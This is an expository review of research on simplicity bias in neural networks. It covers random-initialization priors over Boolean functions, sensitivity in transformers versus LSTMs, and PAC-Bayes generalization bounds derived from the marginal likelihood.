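A function that rare will almost certainly not appear in 10^8 draws, so the estimate comes from extending the measured part of P(K) down to the simplest functions. With only five inputs, the constant functions did appear at σ_w = 8, and P(K) grew exponentially there too. This supports the extrapolation, but the evidence comes from a much smaller system.

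### What the two networks learn

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 entries in a target function's truth table. They stopped training each network as soon as it got every training label right, then tested it on the other 64 entries. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target.

The σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer test errors than the σ_w = 8 networks on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

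The function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned functions more complex than the target. The advantage of σ_w = 1 shrank as the targets became more complex, because a preference for simple functions is less useful for complex targets.

The choice of targets limits this result somewhat. Mingard and colleagues made the targets by shuffling strings with a chosen number of 1s and sorting the results by LZ complexity. They note that the simple strings made this way tend to have low entropy, so a network can do well on them just by favouring the more common label.

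They also tried balanced targets with a simple pattern. Their networks with seven inputs generalized well on the string 1001 repeated 32 times, and even on parity, but these networks were trained on 100 of the 128 entries. Networks with five inputs and 16 training examples did worse than guessing on parity. A large training set can therefore make up for a prior that gives the target a low probability.

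### Capping the complexity

Mingard and colleagues also tested directly whether the complex functions caused the poor generalization. They discarded every function whose LZ complexity exceeded a limit, K_M, and had an unbiased learner choose uniformly at random among the remaining functions that fit the training data. With 100 training examples, only 28 entries of the truth table are unknown, so 2^28 functions (about 268 million) fit the data, few enough for a computer to list them all.

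When K_M was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. Test error was lowest when K_M equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew roughly in proportion to K_M.

Classical learning theory explains the growth. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs matches m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−εm). Among 2^(K_M) candidates, at least one such function is likely to match by luck unless εm exceeds K_M ln 2, so the error can be as high as about K_M ln 2 / m. With 100 examples, that is 21% for a limit of 30 bits and 42% for a limit of 60.

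Mingard and colleagues trained thousands of neural networks and discarded those whose learned function exceeded the complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference to the σ_w = 1 networks, because they rarely learned more complex functions. In one comparison of 10,000 samples, the σ_w = 1 networks never learned a function with an LZ complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 networks never learned one below about 70. For the σ_w = 1 networks, the prior acted much like a limit set by hand, though it did not make complex functions impossible.

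### Predicting the result from the prior

If the prior is responsible for the difference, it should be possible to predict the complexity of the learned functions without simulating any training. Averaged over training sets of size m, the posterior probability of a function with error ε is roughly proportional to P(f)(1 − ε)^m. Grouping the functions by complexity gives the approximation that Mingard and colleagues used:

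P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over the five lowest-error functions of complexity K. The factor falls so fast as ε rises that functions with larger errors matter much less. With 64 training examples, the factor is about 0.08 for a function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs, and about 5 × 10^-20 for one that is wrong on half of them.

P(K) depends only on the network, and the other factor depends only on the target and the number of examples. For both values of σ_w, the predictions captured the main features of the complexity histograms from trained networks, across several targets and training set sizes. Using one or fifty functions instead of five changed little.

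The approximation is rough, because P(K) covers every function of complexity K while the second factor describes only the five best. Mingard and colleagues justify it by its success rather than by a derivation. A referee of their paper asked for a statistical test of how well the histograms agree, and the published version includes numerical measures of their similarity.

### Digits and photographs

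For the image experiments, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until the networks labelled every training image correctly. Test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers. Random networks with larger σ_w were also more likely to compute functions with a high critical sample ratio (CSR).

To make the target more complex, Mingard and colleagues gave 25% or 50% of the MNIST training images random labels. The networks with the stronger simplicity bias did much better when all the labels were correct, and their lead shrank as more labels became random. Boolean functions showed the same pattern. The researchers couldn't calculate the likelihood for systems this large, so they had no predicted posterior to compare with the trained networks. The argument that the same cause is at work therefore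 rests on the resemblance between the MNIST and Boolean results.

### Does the weight scale also affect training?

Changing σ_w affects training as well as the prior. Chaotic layers amplify gradients as well as differences between inputs, which can make a deep network harder to train. Small training steps also change large starting weights relatively little, so a network could fit the training examples while keeping many of its random starting labels on other inputs. The σ_w = 8 networks might generalize badly for that reason, rather than because complex functions fill most of the space of weights that fit the data.

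Some evidence counts against this explanation. All the networks in the comparison fitted their training data perfectly, so the σ_w = 8 networks did not fail to learn. The predictions from P(K) use no information about the optimizer, yet they reproduced the results for both settings. Mingard and colleagues also approximated the posterior of an extremely wide network in a version with squared-error loss, and it closely matched the functions that smaller trained networks found.

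But trainability varied between experiments. When Mingard and colleagues compared values of σ_w using squared error, they used layers of 128 units because networks with 40-unit layers would not converge. They also note that chaotic networks start from complex functions and did not reach simple ones during training. Either explanation could account for this.

ReLU networks are a useful control because their prior barely depends on σ_w. If their test error changed with σ_w, the cause would have to be training. A referee for Mingard and colleagues asked how the test error of ReLU networks behaves.

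In a related experiment in the supplement to *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels. The size of the weights did not affect the complexity of untrained ReLU networks, but it did affect the images that the networks produced after training. They attribute this effect to difficulties in optimization when the starting weights are large. Weight scale can therefore affect what a network learns without changing the prior. The prior probably accounts for most of the gap between the tanh networks, since it predicts their results well, but training may also contribute. That possibility is a greater concern for the image experiments than for the Boolean ones.

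### Each architecture has its own level of complexity

Teney and colleagues changed many parts of the network besides the weight scale. They conclude that random networks tend to compute functions of a particular complexity, which may be low or high depending on the architecture, and that neural networks therefore have no general bias towards simplicity.

They drew weights from the uniform distribution commonly used to start training, scaled them by various factors, and tested networks of up to six layers. Most of the analysis uses networks with two real-valued inputs and the three complexity measures described earlier.

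| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Wider layers or larger threshold terms | No effect |
| Layer normalization | Almost no dependence on weight size |
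| Residual connections | Among the lowest levels with every activation, at any depth |
| Gating | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

ReLU is insensitive to weight size because multiplying its input by a positive number only multiplies its output by the same number. If we double all of a layer's weights and threshold terms, the layer's output doubles but keeps its shape. Tanh doesn't scale this way because larger inputs push it into the flat parts of its curve.

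Layer normalization shifts and rescales the values in a layer so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, which cancels any change in the size of the weights. Most versions then multiply the result by a number that the network learns. Teney and colleagues suggest that this number controls the complexity of the network's function when the activations respond to scale.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the nonlinear function. Gating multiplies a layer's output by a second signal, between 0 and 1, that the network computes from the same input. These products make it easier to build rapidly varying functions.

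Teney and colleagues also designed a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and training adjusts the size and phase of each wave. They call it "unbiased", but with random parameters it produces functions that look like white noise and score as highly complex. This happens because a two-dimensional grid has more high frequencies than low ones, so the high ones dominate when all are treated equally. Trained on part of a photograph, the network reproduced the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the other pixels looked essentially random.

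### When a preference for complexity helps

If good generalization depends on a match between the network and the target, networks that favour complex functions should do better on some tasks. Teney and colleagues tested this with modular arithmetic. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label changes more often as the sum grows, so the target has a higher frequency.

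ReLU networks generalized only on the easiest version, with a divisor of 10, although they could fit the training data for the others perfectly. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned all three versions, provided that Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier on the input to each activation function. The best multiplier was larger for higher-frequency targets. This is good evidence that a weaker simplicity bias can improve generalization.

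A second test used handwritten digits with a band of grey pixels beside them. In the training data, both the digit and the shade of the band predicted the label, but the shade was the simpler clue. When the multiplier was small, the networks relied mostly on the shade. They recognized the digit most accurately at intermediate values and less accurately at higher ones. A strong simplicity bias can therefore lead a network to rely on a simple clue that will not predict the label in new data.

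Teney and colleagues used the multiplier because it imitates larger weights and, they say, has no side effects on optimization. It keeps the weights at their usual size relative to the training steps. But gradients pass through the multiplier at every layer, just as they would through larger weights, so it removes only part of the problem discussed above.

One experiment in the supplement to Teney and colleagues' paper helps separate the effects of architecture and initialization. They trained networks on a photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroyed the learned arrangement but kept the sizes of the weights. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, but tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of the complexity they had gained in training, so their added complexity came partly from larger weights.

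In the other experiment, they trained ReLU and tanh networks first on a rapidly varying pattern and then on a smoother one. The ReLU networks initially kept traces of the first pattern, but these vanished with further training. A complex starting function therefore doesn't determine the result for a ReLU network, at least when training continues for long enough. Teney and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The results also don't settle the question for the σ_w = 8 networks, which used tanh and stopped training at the first perfect fit.

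Matching the target's complexity is not enough to ensure good generalization. On the modular arithmetic tasks, some activation functions failed however Teney and colleagues tuned them. Their formal statement of the theory predicts that, of two architectures, the one closer to the target's complexity will generalize better. These failures suggest that the prediction is too strong.

### Tuning larger models

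Later work has tried similar adjustments on more realistic tasks. Chang and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Teney and colleagues learned new activation functions and found that different tasks benefit from biases of different strength. Inducing a simplicity bias improved performance on image tasks.

Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation functions in convolutional CLIP models and multiplied the layer normalization scale in transformer versions by an adjustable factor. Reducing that factor from 1.5 to 0.9 raised their measure of simplicity bias from 2.64 to 3.31.

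The best strength for the bias depended on the test. After further training, models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images that differed from the training data and on images altered to fool another model, while models with a weaker bias did better on images altered to fool them directly. All of these models had already been trained, so the results are better evidence about how to tune a working network than about the prior of a randomly initialized one.

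### Inbuilt or adjustable?

Mingard and colleagues call the bias an "inbuilt Occam's razor", whereas Teney and colleagues attribute it to particular design choices. Despite this difference, both groups measure a strong simplicity bias in ReLU networks and a much weaker one in deep tanh networks with large weights. Mingard and colleagues regard the σ_w = 8 tanh network as artificial, and people rarely train networks with such settings. Teney and colleagues reply, in effect, that the popular designs are a selected sample, because researchers spent decades discarding designs that worked badly.

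The evidence favours the view of Teney and colleagues that the bias is not a property of neural networks in general, since changing the activation function or the weight scale can remove it. The coding argument from Kolmogorov complexity doesn't determine how strong the bias is, because the formula above satisfies the upper bound with α = 0.8 as well as with α = 1. No one has derived from that argument why ordinary ReLU networks come so close to a flat P(K).

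Mingard and colleagues give the better account of how strong the bias has to be, because saying only that a network prefers simple functions ignores how far complex functions outnumber simple ones. The σ_w = 8 network shows that even a preference of 10^25 to one can be too weak to offset that difference in numbers. They could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1, so they could test the effects of a bias that is too weak but not one that is too strong.

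The two groups also disagree about how much the complexity of random functions varies. Teney and colleagues report that virtually all random ReLU networks have low complexity, with almost no variation. Mingard and colleagues found a flat P(K), which means that random networks compute functions across a wide range of complexities.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of raw scores over a square of real-valued inputs, on a scale that ran up to white noise. Mingard and colleagues turned the scores into labels on 128 separate points. A smooth score can give the same label at every point if it stays above zero, and a fairly irregular set of labels if it crosses zero among those points.

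Most of the evidence on both sides comes from small networks. One referee of the paper by Mingard and colleagues rejected the seven-input system as too unrealistic to support a general claim. Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, which is the puzzle they set out to study, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks give very similar posteriors. Those calculations answer the objection about width, but not the one about inputs. For photographs, nobody can count the functions at each level of complexity, so nobody has tested whether P(K) is flat enough to offset the growth in their number.

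## Are randomly initialized transformers and recurrent networks biased in the same way?

Random transformers and recurrent networks both compute low-sensitivity functions more often than uniform sampling from all functions would produce them. The bias is stronger in transformers, but how much stronger depends heavily on the size of the weights.

Both architectures can classify strings of bits. A transformer turns each bit into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another vector that marks the bit's position. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, with weights computed from those vectors. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and layer normalization rescales the result. The string ends with an extra symbol, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in that symbol's final vector. An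 LSTM, the most common recurrent network in these studies, updates a memory vector after each bit, using the same weights every time, and computes the label from the final memory.

### Sensitivity under random weights

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the sensitivity of random transformers and LSTMs. Sensitivity is the probability that flipping a random input bit changes the network's label. The inputs were strings of 5 to 200 bits, but most of the main results are for 20-bit strings. They drew 75 to 1,000 random networks for each combination of depth, width and other settings.

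They drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, or by one of two versions of Xavier initialization. Xavier initialization, a common starting point for training, gives wider layers smaller weights.

A function chosen uniformly from all functions of 20 bits almost certainly has a sensitivity within 0.001 of 1/2. With weights drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, the transformers clustered at very low sensitivities, while the LSTMs had much higher sensitivities that were still below 1/2. With Xavier initialization, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

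These results count random networks rather than distinct functions, so they resemble P(K), the prior over complexity. Nearly all functions of 20 bits have a sensitivity close to 1/2, so the transformers' bias toward low sensitivity must be strong enough to outweigh how few low-sensitivity functions there are. But people start training from initializations like Xavier, and with those the two architectures are more alike than the results for large weights suggest.

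With weights drawn from a uniform distribution, adding layers raised the sensitivity of both architectures, but even 12-layer transformers stayed far less sensitive than one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers became less sensitive as they got wider or the strings got longer, while the sensitivity of the LSTMs changed little.

Bhattamishra and colleagues are not sure why random transformers have such low sensitivity. They noticed that attention in these networks often put nearly all its weight on a single position. Transformers limited to such attention can compute only functions that fixed-depth AND/OR circuits can, and such circuits have low average sensitivity. This explanation is more plausible for large weights than for Xavier initialization, which should spread attention more evenly.

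A function can have low average sensitivity without following a simple pattern, so these results alone can't show how orderly the transformers' functions are.

### What trained transformers and LSTMs learn

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until both got every label right. The transformers learned much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did. Random labels don't favor any way of labelling new strings, so the difference must come from the architectures or from how training works on them.

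They then used sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. In some experiments they gave a share of the training examples the wrong label.

| Target | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled to fit the data or generalize | Generalized well |
| Parity of 4 of 40 bits | Generalized well | Fitted the training data, but barely beat guessing on new strings |
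| Random functions of 5 of 50 bits, 10% of labels wrong | Generalized perfectly on all ten data sets | Fitted the training data, wrong labels included, but usually scored below 75% on new strings |

On sparse parities with 5% to 20% of the labels wrong, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had learned the rule without memorizing the errors. In some cases they began to memorize the errors after much more training.

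Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias toward low sensitivity doesn't directly explain this success, even though the parity of 4 out of 40 bits has a sensitivity of only 0.1. They also say they don't know why the LSTMs overfit. The transformers also overfitted the 4-bit parity when they had only 1,000 examples, and the researchers could not get them to generalize well when 5 of 100 bits mattered. When the strings varied in length, the two architectures performed about equally well.

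### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this difficulty to attention averaging over positions. In a string of n bits, each bit contributes roughly 1/n of an average. In a transformer without layer normalization, flipping one bit therefore changes the final score by at most a constant divided by n. Computing parity reliably requires the score to change by a fixed amount after every flip, which is impossible once the strings are long enough.

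Layer normalization can get around this limit. It divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation, so if they are nearly equal, it magnifies the small differences between them. Hahn and Rofin measure this magnification by a quantity called the blowup, which is roughly the product of the largest magnifications in each layer. They prove that

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n

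where s is the average number of bits whose flip changes the output, H is the number of attention heads (separate averages computed in each layer), and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity s = n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. Longer strings therefore need larger weights or a larger blowup. For majority, s grows only like √n, and the bound requires no increase in either.

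A large blowup depends on a precise balance between the weights, and small random changes usually destroy it. Hahn and Rofin prove this for transformers whose width (the number of entries in each vector) is more than 12 times their number of layers. Suppose such a transformer outputs exactly +1 or −1, and we shift its weights by a small distance in a random direction. For long enough strings, the average squared change in its output is at least the function's sensitivity, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, which is the squared change when an output moves from +1 or −1 to 0. Any such shift, however small, therefore causes large errors on long enough strings.

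A solution whose output changes this much after a small shift is called sharp. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of transformers trained on parity rose steadily with length. For majority and for copying the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

Hahn and Rofin also tested whether sharpness could explain how transformers generalize. They trained transformers on part of the truth table of a random ten-bit function, and the learned functions were less sensitive than the target. They then trained new transformers on the complete truth tables of the target and the learned functions. The solutions for the learned functions were less sharp, as the theory predicts. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) found that lower sensitivity also went with flatter minima and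 better robustness for functions that aren't Boolean.

The difficulty disappears if the transformer can output intermediate results. To find the parity of a long string, it outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit. With these intermediate results, sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits.

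### Sharpness and prior probability

Sharpness is a property of one setting of the weights, while the prior probability P(f) is the total probability of all the settings that compute f. A function could have many sharp solutions that together fill a large volume. Using sharpness to predict what a network learns also requires assuming that training tends to find flat minima.

However, one step in Hahn and Rofin's proof does concern volume. Nearly all small random shifts in the weights lead to a transformer of limited sensitivity, so highly sensitive transformers fill only a small part of weight space. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) develops this step into a theorem about random weights.

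They draw the weights uniformly from a bounded region and count a string as classified only if its score is at least a fixed margin away from zero. Their theorem concerns insensitive strings, whose label stays the same whichever single bit we flip. If a transformer has L layers and D numbers in each vector, then with probability 1 it has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

insensitive strings of length N, for every sufficiently large N.

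Parity has no insensitive strings, so for long enough inputs a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it. The same is true of parity on a fixed subset of the bits, and even of copying the first bit, because flipping the first bit always changes the label. By comparison, a uniformly random function has at least one insensitive string with probability about 63%, so the theorem does not just reflect how common such functions are.

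The theorem doesn't exclude majority. For about 84% of 100-bit strings, flipping any one bit can't change which bit is more common, so these strings are insensitive under majority. But majority has a higher average sensitivity than copying one bit. On average, about 8 of the 100 bits would each change majority's output if flipped, compared with one bit for copying. Average sensitivity therefore doesn't determine which functions the theorem excludes.

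The theorem may apply only to very long strings. For a transformer with six layers and 512 numbers in each vector, the formula gives more insensitive strings than there are strings until the length N reaches about 310. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers to copy the first bit of strings of length 100, and all of them learned it perfectly. A function can be easy to learn at ordinary lengths even if its prior probability approaches zero as strings get longer, although Kövér and colleagues call functions without insensitive strings unlearnable.

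The margin also matters because the proof shows that flipping a bit changes the score very little, which rules out a jump across the margin. When the label is just the sign of the score, as in most experiments on random networks, even a tiny change can flip the label if the score is near zero.

In practice, layer normalization also adds a small constant to the variance before dividing, which limits the blowup. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this constant, no transformer with bounded weights can compute any non-constant function with the required margin once the strings are long enough. This result restricts what transformers can express, so it would hold even if all the functions they can compute were equally probable.

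Sampling gives more direct evidence about shorter strings. Kövér and colleagues drew 500 transformers with two to six layers for each of four weight distributions, including both Xavier versions, and tested them on strings of 100 bits. The networks included the small constant in layer normalization. For the vast majority of strings, very few or none of the possible single-bit flips changed the label. The results suggest that the number of insensitive strings grows exponentially with length, much faster than the theorem guarantees.

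### When the bias leads to the wrong function

Simplicity can mislead a learner when the inputs contain errors. Suppose that the true label is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1, and that each bit has a 20% chance of being flipped before the learner sees it. When the learner sees four 1s, there is only a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance that the original bits were all 1. The best prediction is therefore always 0, so training on the noisy inputs rewards a constant function even though the true rule is not constant.

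*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a random Boolean function of many bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is less sensitive on average than the true function. When each bit has a 20% chance of being flipped, the paper's formula gives an average sensitivity of about 0.34 for the predictor, compared with 0.5 for the true function.

Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the true function is also the best predictor from noisy inputs. On sparse majorities with an odd number of relevant bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. However, on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight bits, transformers did almost as well as possible on noisy inputs but generally failed to learn the true function.

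This alone doesn't show that a simplicity bias was responsible, because a less sensitive function often also had a lower error on the noisy data. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive alternative had almost the same error. Neither architecture learned the true function. Transformers moved towards the alternative, while LSTMs memorized the training data. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the true function, but only if the reward was the right size.

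The experiment is good evidence that trained transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions, but it does not establish whether that tendency comes from the prior or from the training procedure.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compares transformers with ordinary feed-forward networks on parities that involve half of the input bits. In some experiments, the label matched the parity only part of the time. The transformers handled this noise better, but their accuracy fell more than that of the feed-forward networks as the number of bits grew.

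Much of the transformers' difficulty with large parities came from slow training. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity and 10,000 training steps, the transformer got only 50.6% of its training labels right. With ten times as many steps, it got every training and test label right.

Low prior probability alone can't explain the difference between the architectures, since wide random ReLU networks rarely compute parity either. The comparison is also limited because, at the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network, and the two used different learning rates and regularization.

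### Random transformers that generate sequences

A transformer can also generate a sequence by repeatedly predicting the next symbol and adding it to the input. Teney and colleagues report that transformers with random weights produce low-complexity sequences, and that changing the architecture can raise or lower that complexity. They conclude that these biases come from the transformer's components. Among these components, residual connections kept complexity low in feed-forward networks, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised it.

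Teney and colleagues also cite Goldblum and colleagues, who found that language models with random weights are biased toward sequences of low complexity. Both results extend the evidence beyond single labels, but a simple sequence doesn't imply a simple function. A network that repeats one symbol forever produces a very simple sequence, even if it would respond to other inputs in complicated ways.

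Trained language models can also prefer simple explanations, but this preference needn't have been present in their random initial weights. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on either the previous symbol or the previous three. When a new sequence fitted both descriptions, the transformers used the simpler one. GPT-4 did the same when examples were consistent with both copying one bit and taking the majority of three others. Deora and colleagues explain this as Bayesian inference from the examples in the prompt, by a model that has learned from a range of tasks.

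None of these studies measures how likely a large language model with random weights is to compute a given function from text to predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so even in a larger sample, almost no two random models would compute exactly the same function. To measure this, researchers would first have to decide which differences count. The likelihood used for Boolean functions also would not work, because it is zero for any function that makes an error, and language models don't predict their training text perfectly.

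The theorems of Hahn and Rofin and of Kövér and colleagues cover transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so these theorems don't settle the question.

There is little evidence from real text, and it is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to tell positive from negative film reviews and measured how often replacing a word changed the prediction. Unlike in the Boolean experiments, the transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

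## Can the prior be turned into a guarantee on test error?

Yes, the prior can be turned into a guarantee for a learner that picks its function from the Bayesian posterior. Such a learner probably has a low test error if the marginal likelihood P(S) is high enough, where P(S) is the probability that a random network labels the whole training set S correctly. The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in 1998. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the prior over functions.

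### Deriving the bound

A simpler bound shows where the guarantee comes from. As noted earlier, a function f that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs matches m independent training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Fix a prior P before seeing any data, choose a small total risk δ, and give each function a share δP(f) of that risk. If (1 − ε)^m is no greater than a function's share, the function fits the training set by luck with at most that probability. The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no such function fits. Every function that does fit then satisfies

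−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

This bound is often weak, because a single function can have a minute probability even if the functions that fit S are common as a group. The PAC-Bayes theorem therefore covers a whole distribution Q over functions, which may depend on the data. Let ε now be the average true error of functions drawn from Q, and ê their average error on the training set. In the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, from John Langford and Matthias Seeger, every Q satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

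ê ln(ê/ε) + (1 − ê) ln[(1 − ê)/(1 − ε)] ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[Q(f)/P(f)] over functions drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals the prior P and grows as Q moves away from it.

Now let Q be the posterior. All its functions fit the training set, so ê = 0 and the left side becomes −ln(1 − ε). Each of them has Q(f) = P(f)/P(S), so Q(f)/P(f) is always 1/P(S), and the divergence is ln(1/P(S)). This gives

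−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. The bound requires only that the prior is fixed in advance, that the training and test examples come independently from the same source, and that some function in the prior fits the labels.

With m = 10,000 examples, two classes and δ = 0.05, the term ln(2m/δ) is only 12.9. Under a uniform prior, P(S) is 2^-10,000, or about 10^-3010, and the bound on ε is 0.501, which is useless because guessing does as well. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, Valle Pérez and colleagues report a bound of 0.134. This corresponds to a P(S) of about 10^-619, which is about 2,400 orders of magnitude higher than under the uniform prior.

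P(S) is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the training set. Without its small terms, the bound is 1 − P(S)^(1/m), which is one minus the geometric mean of these m probabilities. This mean is 0.5 for the uniform prior and about 0.87 for the convolutional network.

### Estimating P(S)

A probability of 10^-619 is far too small to measure by sampling, so Valle Pérez and colleagues again use the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks. The calculation has three steps.

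1. Compute the kernel, that is, the covariances between the scores on the training images. Fully connected ReLU networks have an exact formula. For more complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, draw many random networks and estimate the covariances from their scores.
2. Threshold the scores, which makes P(S) the probability of one pattern of signs out of 2^m.
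3. Approximate that probability by expectation propagation. This method replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until each has nearly the same effect on the mean and variance as the condition it replaces. A product of Gaussians is easy to integrate.

The amount of computation grows as the cube of the number of examples, m, because it involves inverting an m × m matrix. Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at around 100,000 examples.

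Even large errors in P(S) change the bound little, because the bound divides the logarithm of P(S) by m − 1. If the logarithm for the convolutional network were off by 10%, P(S) would change by 62 orders of magnitude, but the bound would only move to 0.122 or 0.146. In the small-scale check against sampled networks, however, expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities. Overestimating P(S) makes the bound too low, so the published values are only estimates of the guaranteed bound.

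### Errors and bounds on three image collections

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a convolutional network with four hidden layers and a fully connected network with one hidden layer on 10,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They merged the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five. Training stopped when the network labelled every training image correctly. The last column of the table was calculated from the bounds, with δ = 0.05.

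| Images | Network | Test error | Bound | Implied P(S), about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | 10^-619 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | 10^-798 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | 10^-830 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | 10^-899 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | 10^-2876 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | 10^-3164 |

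The bounds are between 1.5 and 6 times the true error, and they rank the three collections correctly by difficulty. This is a good result for networks with far more weights than examples, because classical bounds for such networks usually exceed 100%.

In the last row, the bound of 0.518 is worse than the 0.501 from a uniform prior, so the estimated P(S) is lower than if every labelling were equally likely. The network still labelled about two thirds of the test images correctly. This is possible because confident mistakes lower P(S) more than random guesses do. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to ln(1/P(S)), while a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. A high P(S) guarantees a low error, but the error can also be low when P(S) is low.

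Valle Pérez and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. The networks could still fit all the labels, but their test error rose. The bound also rose for all three collections and both networks, as P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. A bound that depends only on what a network can express would have stayed the same.

These results depend on the variances chosen for the random weights. For the fully connected network, Valle Pérez and colleagues set the standard deviation parameters for weights and threshold terms to 10. With a value of 1, the bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. They also measured the variance of the weights after training and found it about ten times smaller than the variances they had used. With the measured values, every bound was above 50%, even when no labels were randomized. So the bounds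 are useful for particular priors, and we can't tell from a trained network's weights which prior to use.

### A guarantee for a single network

The bound above limits the average error over the posterior, but people use one trained network. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore proved a version for a single function f drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and then at least 1 − γ over the choice of f,

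−ln(1 − ε(f)) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1)

The extra certainty barely raises the bound. For the convolutional network on MNIST, a γ of one in a million gives a bound of 0.135, compared with 0.134 for the average. Nearly every function in the posterior therefore has a low error.

This also makes the result less dependent on how closely training matches Bayesian sampling. Suppose SGD's probability of finding any given function were never more than 10^20 times that function's posterior probability. We could then set γ to 5 × 10^-22, which would keep the chance of finding a function that violates the bound below 5%, and the bound would rise only to 0.138. But no theorem limits SGD in this way, and Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on experiments that compare SGD with the posterior. For networks trained in the usual way, the bound is therefore a prediction rather than a guarantee.

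### Tests on learning curves and architectures

A bound can be valid and still follow the wrong trends. For example, some bounds that depend on the size of the weights get worse as the training set grows, although the true error falls. Valle-Pérez and Louis propose seven criteria for judging a theory of generalization and assess their own bound as follows.

| Criterion | Result for the marginal-likelihood bound |
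|---|---|
| Follows the complexity of the data | Met |
| Follows the size of the training set | Met |
| Follows differences between architectures | Met, except for width, which the Gaussian process ignores |
| Follows differences between optimizers | Not met, because the calculation doesn't involve the optimizer |
| Comes close to the true error | Met |
| Is cheap to compute | Partly met |
| Is rigorous | Partly met: exact for Bayesian sampling, but not for SGD or for the approximations to P(S) |

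The evidence comes from more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, again with two classes. The architectures ranged from simple fully connected networks to large convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

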